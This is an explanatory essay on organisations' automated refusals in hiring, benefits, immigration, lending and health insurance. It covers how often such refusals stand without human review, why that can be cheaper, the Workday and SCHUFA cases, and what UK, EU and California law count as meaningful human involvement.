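# Automated refusals by organisations and the staffing of human review

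## How a refusal is automated and where a person can check it

An automated refusal is a decision against a person in which software determines the outcome. For example, a health insurer denies a claim, an employer rejects an application, a bank turns down a loan or an online platform closes an account. Organisations use such software mostly because they receive more cases than their staff can read. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists several advantages of automated decision-making (ADM) in *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?*: employers can handle large numbers of applications quickly and consistently, and there is evidence that people see automated processes as potentially fairer than human ones. Many organisations also promise that a person checks the result, or will check it on request.

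The value of that promise depends on whether automated refusals stand until somebody acts against them, what changes when an organisation employs more reviewers or has to give reasons, and how minimal review affects outcomes. Answering these questions requires knowing where in the process the software decides and where a person could still step in. A job application is a convenient example because makers of recruitment software publish their instructions.

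### From application to rejection

The software company SAP sells a recruiting system. In an exercise from its training lesson *Setting Up Prescreening Question Functionality*, a recruiter adds screening questions to a vacancy before anyone has applied. Three of the questions are scored, two worth 25 points and one worth 50, and the recruiter sets the required score at 75. A further question asks whether the applicant can work weekends. The recruiter marks it as a "disqualifier", with "yes" as the correct answer.

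The applicant then fills in the form and the software adds up the points. Anyone below 75 receives the status "Auto Disqualified", and their row on the recruiter's screen turns pink. To reach 75, an applicant needs to answer the 50-point question and at least one of the two 25-point questions correctly. Someone who gets only the two 25-point questions right has 50 points and is disqualified.

The weekend question works separately from the points. According to SAP's support note *How Pre-Screening Questions Feature Works in Recruiting Module*, a wrong answer to a disqualifier removes the applicant regardless of their score on the rest. Recruiters cannot use free-text questions as disqualifiers, because the system cannot identify a correct answer. So an applicant who could work Saturdays but not Sundays has to pick "yes" or "no", with no room to explain in the question.

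The threshold turns a score into a refusal. Without it, a recruiter who read the file of an applicant scoring 50 might well decide that the missing answer did not matter. With the threshold set at 75, that applicant is refused without anyone having to read the file. Recruiters can still open a disqualified applicant's answers, but the process does not require them to. SAP presents this as a benefit, saying that screening questions remove the need to review every application.

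Other employers replace the questions with a model that produces a suitability or "fit" score from a CV, written answers or a behavioural game. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes how the system analyses the application, scores or ranks it, and may reject anyone below a set threshold before a recruiter sees it. Even without a fixed threshold, a manager who reads from the top of a ranked list and stops when the interview slots are full will not read the applications at the bottom.

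Data protection law may treat a fixed rule and a score differently. The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. The software applies that rule, but a human made the decision. A lettings platform, by contrast, makes its own decision when it weighs a person's rental history and behaviour to determine whether they can rent a property. The weekend question looks more like the payment card rule, and the fit score more like the lettings platform. Both are automated refusals in the sense used here, because software sets the outcome for the individual.

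The organisation then notifies the person, usually by email. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes one employer's automatically generated rejection, which does not tell the candidate how to ask for human review, supply further information or challenge the result. Another employer mentioned the right to human review in its emails but had no method for handling the requests. Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely query a decision, and the ICO could not explain why. Candidates may be satisfied with the decision, or they may not know that they can ask for a review.

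This kind of rejection is a *default refusal*, which takes effect and stays in effect unless someone acts to change it. The applicant with 50 points stays rejected if neither the applicant nor the recruiter acts.

Employers often describe the same software as *decision support*, meaning that it advises a person who then decides. A recruiter who reads every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding is using it that way. In data protection law, a *solely automated decision* is one with no meaningful human involvement, such as when a lender's system turns down an online credit application and nobody looks at it. *Token review*, where a person formally approves the software's output without considering the case, is harder to classify. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the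 scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says that most of the employers the regulator spoke to thought they were using decision support, but the evidence they supplied pointed to solely automated decisions. The report makes clear that these were voluntary conversations and not an audit, so they cannot establish how common the practice is. They do show that one hiring round can contain both kinds of decision, with only a glance at candidates rated red but genuine human review for those rated green, by someone who considers the case itself and has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome.

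### Where a person can enter

A person can check the software's work before the refusal takes effect, after the applicant complains, or in a later audit of a sample of cases. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), calls the check before the decision "human involvement" and the review a person can demand afterwards "human intervention", and it warns organisations not to confuse the two. The consultation on this guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026).

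A check before the refusal takes effect can prevent the harm altogether, because the vacancy is still open and the applicant doesn't have to notice the error or complain. It is also the most expensive arrangement, because somebody has to read every file that the software would refuse, which is the work the software was meant to save. Nor can it supply facts missing from the file. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, mentions software that rejects applicants who live too far away, even if they intend to move, or who have gaps in their CVs caused by serious illness. A careful reviewer might wonder about the gap, but only the applicant can explain it. The reviewer may also simply follow the score. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can reliably provide the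 oversight such policies require.

Review after a complaint brings in facts that the automated decision lacked. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection statute, requires it for significant decisions that are solely automated. People must receive information about the decision and be able to give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But this review reaches only those who know they can complain, suspect a mistake and take the trouble to act. It also comes late. An organisation has up to a month to act on a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. A vacancy may be filled sooner, and a reversal after that can correct the record but not give the applicant the interview. The ICO therefore expects employers to correct a mistake quickly enough to keep the candidate in the running.

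The same guidance gives a hypothetical example in which finding mistakes depends on rejected applicants complaining. A company buys screening software that is 99.9 percent accurate and receives 20,000 applications. The ICO estimates that the software is likely to eliminate 20 suitable people. That is the maximum, because 99.9 percent accuracy means 20 errors in total, and some of those might be unsuitable people let through. The company cannot tell which rejections are mistakes, so the ICO's solution is to tell all candidates that the software removes only people who fail the stated criteria. A rejected applicant who meets them can then recognise the mistake and object.

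A later audit can check refusals that nobody has challenged. In American unemployment insurance, state agencies investigate a random sample of paid and denied claims every week to see whether each decision was correct, as WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* explains to claimants. Because the sample is random, it includes people who never complained, and an agency can use it to estimate how often its refusals are wrong, which it could not do from complaints alone. But the ICO also tells organisations to watch how often reviewers change challenged decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

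An audit does not by itself help the people outside the sample. The ICO therefore does not accept spot checks as human involvement, because some decisions go unchecked, or as human intervention, because the applicant does not trigger them. An audit helps those people only if the organisation acts on the fault it finds and reviews the old cases. Recruitment software can make that review fairly easy. When a recruiter changes the scoring on a vacancy, SAP's system offers to re-evaluate the people who have already applied, which may "un-disqualify" some of them. This helps them as long as the vacancy is still open.

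### Two kinds of error, one of them hard to see

A refusal or approval is wrongful if the organisation's own rules, correctly applied to the facts, would not support it. A stricter threshold tends to shut out more suitable people, while a looser one lets in more unsuitable people. To set the threshold sensibly, an organisation would need to know how often it makes each mistake, but it usually knows this for only one of them.

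Organisations can see when accepting someone was a mistake, because a bad hire misses targets and a bad borrower misses payments. But an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the "label" is the outcome that a model should learn to predict. In the notation of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker sees the outcome *Y* only for people it accepted, where the decision *A* equals 1. Any measure of performance that uses only those people misses whatever is going wrong among the rejected.

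The paper also distinguishes two situations that call for different remedies. In one, the outcome exists for everyone but is hidden; in the other, it exists only if the applicant is accepted. An auditor can go back and check whether a refused applicant held the required licence on the day of the refusal, but cannot look up how well that applicant would have done the job. Audits of refused cases are therefore much better at finding misapplied rules than bad predictions.

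Bad predictions can also perpetuate themselves. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) imagines a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed below average. The firm's records then contain few of the strongest women who applied, and software trained on those records can learn that women perform worse. The software then refuses women, so the firm gets no new evidence to correct it.

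*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tries to overcome this problem using applications to a Fortune 500 firm, which knew the outcome only for applicants it had interviewed. The firm assigned applicants at random to screeners, some stricter than others. If the strict screeners had been spotting weaknesses that the lenient ones missed, the applicants they let through should have done better later. They did not, which suggests that the extra refusals did not benefit the firm.

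The three economists then compared two kinds of software. A conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An "exploring" model also gave weight to uncertainty, so that of two applicants with the same prediction it ranked higher the one it had less information about, and it was updated with the results. They estimated that the firm would hire 32 percent of the conventional model's picks and 27 percent of the exploring model's, compared with 10 percent for its human recruiters. But the conventional model would cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4 to 4.2 percent, while the exploring model would raise it to 24.3 percent. These estimates measure whether the firm would hire the applicants, not how well they would do the job. Still, the result counts in favour of automation, and it shows that an organisation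 can learn about the people it would normally refuse by accepting some of them.

Wrongful refusals sometimes go unseen because nobody counts them. The US food aid programme, SNAP, judges states by a payment error rate. The anti-poverty organisation CLASP (2023) points out that this rate includes every benefit paid to an ineligible household but leaves out eligible households that a state refused any benefit. In an example from FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, a state issues $10 million in a month, pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000, so its error rate is 6 percent. If the state had also wrongly refused households entitled to another $1 million, the rate would still be 6 percent.

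The US Department of Agriculture checks SNAP refusals separately. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, the check covers cases where a state denied, suspended or ended benefits. It assesses whether the decision was accurate, whether the state followed its procedures, and whether the notice was clear and everything happened on time. In unemployment insurance, states have had to audit paid claims since 1987, but the audits have included denied claims only since 2001, according to the US Department of Labor.

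### Systems that automate only approvals

Some organisations avoid automated refusals by letting software approve applications but never refuse them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, does this with certain applications. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool for visitor records that approves the eligibility part of the most routine files and passes all the others to an officer, who approves most of them. An officer also does the security and criminal checks on every file, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's approval. IRCC also states in a briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, that none of its AI tools can make or recommend a refusal.

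When recruitment software misjudges a good applicant, it rejects them, but when the Canadian tool fails to recognise a straightforward file, its design means the applicant only waits longer for an officer. The tool can still wrongly approve applications, but an organisation is better placed to notice those errors.

The protection depends on officers reviewing the remaining files with an open mind, which critics doubt always happens. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation against other evidence, even though the system officially makes no recommendation. IRCC replies that its tools neither make nor alter decisions, and that refused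 applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, notes that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted their file, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether the software played a part.

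## How often organisations let automated refusals stand, and why

Most evidence on how often automated refusals stand without review comes from employer interviews and business surveys, which give very different impressions. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their use of automation in hiring. In March 2026 the regulator concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely making solely automated decisions, though most of those it spoke to thought they were not.

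### What employers told the UK regulator

The employers used these tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 places. Employers generally said a person was involved because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked the candidates to go forward. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom. Managers only had to pick the successful candidates, so nobody had to decide to refuse these people.

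The "decision support" label also affected what applicants could do about a refusal. Employers who thought it applied to their tools had not set up the safeguards the law requires for solely automated decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

The ICO's study is good evidence that employers mislabel their systems, but weak evidence of how many do. The ICO gives no percentages, and it looked at how employers organise hiring, not at what happened to applicants, so it doesn't know how many refusals nobody read or how many were wrongful. Employers also chose whether to take part. Those with the worst practices may have stayed away, which would make the findings too favourable, but those that automate very little also had less reason to talk to the regulator, and their absence would make the findings too bleak.

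### Why surveys find so little automation

In the same month, the ICO published a draft impact assessment for its new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Its figures, drawn from several surveys, suggest that automated decisions are rare and that people usually check what the software produces. A survey of recruiters cited in the ICO's recruitment study suggests otherwise.

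| Who or what the survey covered | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK businesses handling digitised personal data, 2024 | Use automated decision-making | 1% |
| Large firms in the same survey | Use automated decision-making | 10% |
| UK businesses that have adopted AI | Check its outputs | 84% |
| UK businesses that have adopted AI | Check its outputs significantly | 67% |
| UK businesses that have adopted AI | Have no oversight at all | 2% |
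| AI applications at UK financial firms, 2024 | Involve automated decision-making | 55% |
| AI applications at UK financial firms, 2024 | Are fully autonomous | 2% |
| 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals | Automate rejections entirely | 37% |

The way organisations label their decisions can explain part of the gap. An organisation that believes its managers are meaningfully involved will report in good faith that it makes no solely automated decisions. In the ICO's earlier example, a manager glances at the red-rated candidates and rejects them. That manager's company could answer "no" to the question about automated decisions and "yes" to the question about checking outputs. The ICO's impact assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved, but the ICO's own recruitment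 study gives a reason to doubt that inference.

Whether automated decisions count as common or rare in finance depends on the definition. In the survey of financial firms, more than half of AI applications involve some form of automated decision-making, but only one in fifty runs without any human involvement.

The 84 percent figure covers all kinds of AI, including uses that don't involve decisions about people. A company is checking outputs if it corrects the letters its chatbot drafts, or if it reads every application the software recommends but none that it rejects. The question about checking therefore provides little information about refusals.

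The 1 percent is a share of businesses rather than decisions, so a sole trader counts as much as the company with 10,000 applicants, which has to turn away at least 9,900 of them each year. Since large firms are far more likely to report automated decision-making, the share of people who receive such decisions could be well above the share of firms that make them. The survey can also miss refusals made by fixed rules. Employers told the ICO about "kill questions", such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, which remove anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO treats these as fixed rules and not as decisions, so a company could answer the survey accurately and leave out all such refusals.

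The recruiters' 37 percent is probably closer to what happens in hiring, because the question was about rejections and the respondents work with them. However, it comes from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, and it describes recruiters rather than businesses in general. For the United States, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a report by the careers company MyPerfectResume in which half of employers said their tools reject "up to 50%" of applications before a person looks at them. That figure is harder to use, because "up to 50%" includes employers whose software rejects only 1 percent of applicants.

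None of these surveys gives a usable rate of unreviewed refusals. But together with the ICO's interviews, they suggest that organisations are likely to understate how often software makes the decision when they describe their own systems.

### The case against Workday

An American lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence about one widely used system. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications, and says more than 11,500 organisations use it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 without getting one.

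According to Sellers, Mobley alleges that the rejections often came within minutes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes a slightly slower one from the insurer Unum, which rejected Mobley less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another employer took until the following month. Judge Rita Lin thought that rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that software had decided. The court had to accept Mobley's allegations as true at that stage, so it did not find that software had in fact decided. A quick rejection could also come from a simple screening question that the employer wrote. That would still be an automated refusal, but it would not be evidence about Workday's AI.

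A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". In court the company said that employers can turn its AI features on or off or ignore them, and that the AI cannot reject anyone without some participation by the employer. But an employer that sets a cut-off once, before anyone has applied, has also participated, so Workday's statement can be true even if nobody read a particular application.

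Lin let the case continue without settling this point. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In it, she reasoned that Workday's software can take part in a decision without making it alone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" rating may harm an applicant even if a recruiter makes the decision to reject them. But Lin also said that Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet if its software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen. The ICO similarly distinguishes between a fixed rule and a score.

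Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from its headquarters there. She also let one applicant pursue a claim that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add either. She did not decide whether the software discriminated against anybody.

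The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs have since asked to bring a class action and that the court has set a hearing for March 2027. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored them, Bot Mutiny reports.

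No one has yet proved that Workday's AI rejected applicants without a person reviewing them, or that its scores put older, Black or disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs may be unable to get some of the evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge allowed Workday to keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make the company hand over its customers' applicant data. The plaintiffs can still ask the employers for that data, but some employers have replied that Workday should supply it.

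Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its platform during the period in dispute, and gave this as a reason not to notify everyone affected. The court called this a rough estimate. The figure covers all rejections, including those by recruiters who read the whole file, so it is not a count of automated refusals. Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would establish only that the software discriminated, not how often recruiters relied on it without reading the file.

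### When it is cheaper not to look

Organisations may let automated refusals stand because this can be cheaper than reviewing them. Routine review means paying staff to check every case, while an unreviewed refusal costs almost nothing unless the person appeals, and many people do not. An appeal usually costs more than a routine review, but the organisation pays only for the people who appeal. It also risks losing a lawsuit, a customer or a good recruit, but the expected cost of these losses is spread over all its refusals. If it expects appeals and these losses together to cost less than reviewing every refusal, an organisation that wants to keep its costs down will not review them.

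Written as a formula, leaving refusals automatic is cheaper when

*a × C + L < R*

where *a* is the appeal rate, *C* the cost of handling an appeal, *L* the expected legal and commercial loss per refusal, and *R* the cost of reviewing one case.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs $20, an appeal costs $100 and 10 percent of the people refused appeal. Appeals then cost an average of $10 per refusal. For the ICO's company, which has 9,900 people to turn away, reviewing everyone would cost $198,000 and handling the appeals would cost $99,000. Leaving the refusals automatic is cheaper as long as the legal and commercial risk is below $10 per refusal. If that risk were zero, the two options would cost the same at an appeal rate of 20 percent.

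The formula understates the cost of review because it leaves out appeals made after a person has reviewed the case. If 4 percent of refusals still led to an appeal, review would cost $24 per refusal instead of $20.

This calculation leaves out the applicant's loss. Suppose 5 in every 100 refusals of benefit claims are wrongful, and each wrongful refusal costs the claimant $2,000. The average loss is then $100 per refusal, or $50 if appeals correct half of the mistakes. By spending an extra $10 per refusal, the agency could prevent up to $50 of loss, but the gain would go to claimants rather than the agency. (In hiring, part of the applicant's loss is a gain for whoever gets the job instead, but nobody gains in this way when a benefit or medical treatment is refused.) Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality. The ICO uses the same idea in its impact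 assessment when it notes that individuals often bear the delays, stress and unfair outcomes when automated decisions go wrong.

The formula also creates an unfortunate incentive, because an organisation can reduce its costs just as well by receiving fewer appeals as by making fewer mistakes. The employer whose rejection emails did not mention human review kept its appeal rate down, intentionally or not.

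This calculation can describe what organisations do even if nobody carries it out. A hiring manager with 10,000 applications and a week to fill the interview slots has the same reason not to read them all.

### Costs that could tip the balance

A business that wrongly refuses people may lose good recruits or paying customers. In the example above, if one refusal in 100 cost an employer $1,500 by turning away someone it should have hired, the average loss would be $15 per refusal. With the $10 for appeals, the total would be $25, more than the $20 for a review, so the employer would save money by reading the applications.

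Commercial pressure protects people from mistaken refusals best where their custom is valuable and they can take it elsewhere. A lender loses the interest it would have earned from every good borrower it turns away. An employer with 100 applicants per job may find someone almost as good further down the list, and the loss of the better applicant doesn't show up in its accounts. An insurer that refuses a claim keeps the money, but loses future premiums if the customer leaves. Benefit claimants usually have no other agency to go to.

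Regulators can also make unreviewed refusals more expensive. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the ICO's recruitment study as a strong signal that enforcement may follow where employers fall short. But organisations will weigh a possible penalty by how likely they think it is, and the study was voluntary and named nobody.

Lawsuits also raise the question of who is liable when a vendor's tool discriminates. At a hearing before the 2024 ruling in the Workday case, Lin asked about a vendor that sells employers a tool that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail if the employer did not know. The court concluded that apparently nobody would be liable in that case unless vendors can be liable as agents of their customers. It allowed claims against vendors on that basis,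 which puts some of the legal risk on the company that designs the software. Lawyers quoted by Sellers warn that employers are still responsible for mistakes made by their vendors' tools.

This may still not lead to more human review. Discrimination law concerns differences in outcomes between groups, and an employer can try to reduce its legal risk by testing and adjusting the software, which costs much less than having someone read every application. That would help applicants if the software was biased, but it would do little for someone excluded by a badly chosen threshold for reasons unrelated to race, age or disability.

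Another objection is that automation has benefits, so its low cost is not a sign of neglect. Employers told the ICO that they hired faster, that candidates did better in the final stages and that new staff stayed longer. These are the employers' own reports, and they concern the people who were hired. But a quick answer also helps people who would have been refused anyway, and software applies the same rule however busy the day is. In the hiring experiment by Li, Raymond and Bergman, algorithms also picked candidates whom the firm was more likely to hire than those its recruiters chose. If reviewers do not improve on the software's accuracy, the $20 is wasted.

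I think this is a good argument for using software, but a weaker one for letting it refuse people. Most of the gain in speed comes from cases that are easy to approve. An organisation can automate those approvals and send the other cases to a person, as Canada's immigration department does.

 The saving is smaller in hiring, where most applicants have to receive a refusal, than in health insurance, where insurers approve most requests.

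### Two American approaches to medical approvals

American health insurers have promised something close to the Canadian arrangement. Many treatments in the United States need prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must agree in advance to cover them. In June 2025 dozens of insurers, coordinated by their trade association AHIP, voluntarily pledged to require it less often and to answer faster. From 2027 they aim to give at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time, if the doctor has sent all the necessary documents. They also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review requests that insurers decline to approve for clinical reasons.

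The speed target applies to approvals, so refusing people faster doesn't help an insurer meet it. But the promise of review covers only clinical refusals, so software could still refuse a request over a missing form or an excluded service without review.

In the same week, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot. CMS runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation, but the pilot introduces it in six states from January 2026 for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. Technology companies assess the requests with the help of AI. If doctors don't request prior authorisation, their claims are reviewed before Medicare pays them.

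CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for measures of quality, rather than a fee for each refusal, but the effect on an individual request can be similar. If a treatment cost $5,000 and the company's share were 10 percent (both figures are invented), a refusal that stood would earn it $500 and an approval nothing. These companies therefore have a reason to want refusals beyond the saving on staff described in the economic argument above.

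CMS requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision that a request does not meet Medicare's rules, so software cannot refuse a request alone. But a clinician whose employer earns more from refusals could still approve the software's recommendations without considering them. The risk of such token review depends largely on how closely CMS checks the refusals and how heavily the quality measures count against the savings.

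### What the law makes the default

The law can determine whether an organisation has to involve a person from the start or only when somebody objects. Until February 2026, UK law generally prohibited organisations from making solely automated decisions with significant effects unless the person had given explicit consent, a contract made the decision necessary, or another law required or authorised it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may now make such decisions in most circumstances if they provide safeguards, including information and a way to obtain human intervention. The ICO explains that the earlier restrictions now apply only to decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

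In the invented example, an employer that could not rely on one of the exceptions used to have to review every case, at $20 each. It can now offer a review to those who ask and spend an average of $10, plus the cost of informing people. The change makes the appeal rate much more important, because a person may never consider the application of someone who does not object. The ICO says employers may choose either route, but to avoid the safeguards they must meaningfully involve a person in every decision about every candidate.

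The old rule may have protected fewer people than its wording suggests. The ICO collected its evidence from employers before the change took effect, so many of them were probably making decisions that the law then allowed only in exceptional cases. The ICO did not ask which exception they relied on, to avoid confusion while the law was changing, so its study cannot show that they broke the law. But employers who believe they are using decision support will not apply either the old prohibition on automated decisions or the new safeguards.

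The European Union still takes the older approach. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, with the same kinds of exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this rule in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would list the situations in which such decisions are allowed instead of starting from a right not to face them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then use software to refuse a loan application without showing that its staff were unable to handle it. The proposal cannot change the law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on a text.

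## What makes human review genuine

UK and EU rules on solely automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, so an organisation that wants to avoid them has to show that its reviewers actually assess the decisions. Reviewers need authority, competence, the relevant information and enough time, and they have to act before the refusal takes effect. If any of these is missing, even a conscientious reviewer can fail to stop a wrongful refusal.

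### A loan officer with one thing missing

In a hypothetical case, a bank's software recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's income fell last year. Her payslips show that she was on parental leave, and the bank's rules require staff to use the normal salary in such cases, so the refusal would be wrongful. A loan officer reviews the recommendation before the bank replies.

A bank officer who reviews refusals lacks authority if they can spot a mistake but cannot act on it. The bank might let officers confirm a refusal but send every proposed approval to a regional manager, who always says no. An officer who loses part of a bonus each time they overrule the software also lacks real authority, even if the rules allow them to overrule it. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), argued in a 2025 draft that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule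 an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

An officer lacks competence if they read the payslips but don't know the parental leave rule, or if they treat the credit score as a fact about the applicant rather than a prediction that may be wrong. Under the ICO's draft guidance, reviewers should understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They also need to know the subject, since a data scientist could understand the score and know nothing about lending.

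The officer needs both the file and the grounds for the recommendation. If they see only a score and last year's income, they cannot find out about the leave. If they have the whole file but no reason for the recommendation, they may check the credit history, find nothing wrong and assume that the recommendation rests on something they haven't seen. But more information is not always better. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the ICO considered it good practice to show hiring managers only relevant information about candidates, because this may reduce unintended bias.

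If a bank gives an officer two minutes to review a file that takes ten to read, the officer will probably read the summary and accept it.

Even a careful review can come too late. If the software emails a refusal on Monday and the officer corrects it on Thursday, the applicant may already have lost the house to another buyer. The ICO therefore requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision. A review after a complaint can still be genuine if a reversal would make a difference to the applicant, but the original refusal remains solely automated.

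Finally, even when the bank provides the authority, training, information and time, the officer may approve the refusal without opening the file. Only the officer can consider the case, and this is the hardest part of the review for anyone else to observe.

### How the legal tests differ

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The article does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The ICO explains that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. Article 22D lets the government specify in regulations which cases count as meaningful involvement.

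The ICO's guidance gives more detail, but the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft that will later inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The draft also says that designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions, because the design comes long before anyone applies. Typing in the data does not count either. As an example that does count, the ICO describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO does not say whether the manager in this example asked why the employee was late.

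The word "meaningful" appears in the UK definition of a solely automated decision but not in Article 22C, which gives people a right to "human intervention" afterwards. The law enforcement rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018* are more explicit. They let an authority withhold the usual safeguards, for reasons such as national security, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement. An organisation could argue that Article 22C permits a lighter check, but the right to contest a decision would be worth little if the reviewer could not change it.

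Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". As Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than symbolic, and the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A mere click therefore doesn't take a decision outside the rule, although it would if Article 22 were read literally.

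In July 2025, California's privacy regulator finalised its rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that wording.

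| Condition | ICO draft guidance | EU guidelines | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To alter the decision | To change the decision | To make or change the decision |
| Competence | Understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Competent to change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Data and factors on which the decision was based | All relevant data | The output and any other relevant information |
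| Time per case | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Before the refusal takes effect | Required | Implied | Implied |

The Dutch regulator's final guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This would matter to a loan applicant whose income fell last year because of parental leave. If the software used only last year's income, an officer who checks only that figure will find it correct and won't discover the leave. The ICO calls its own list non-exhaustive, so it could ask for the same, but an employer reading the draft might not realise this.

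None of the three lists mentions time. An organisation could write a policy that satisfies every item and still give its reviewers thirty seconds per case. A regulator could object that nobody can consider a long file in thirty seconds, but it would first have to find out how long the work takes.

### When a credit score is already the decision

These tests work only if it is clear who takes the decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice had to settle whether a company that only supplies a score can count as taking the decision.

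SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from the agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

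On 7 December 2023 the Court rejected that argument. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The Court was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the lender took a decision. They would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

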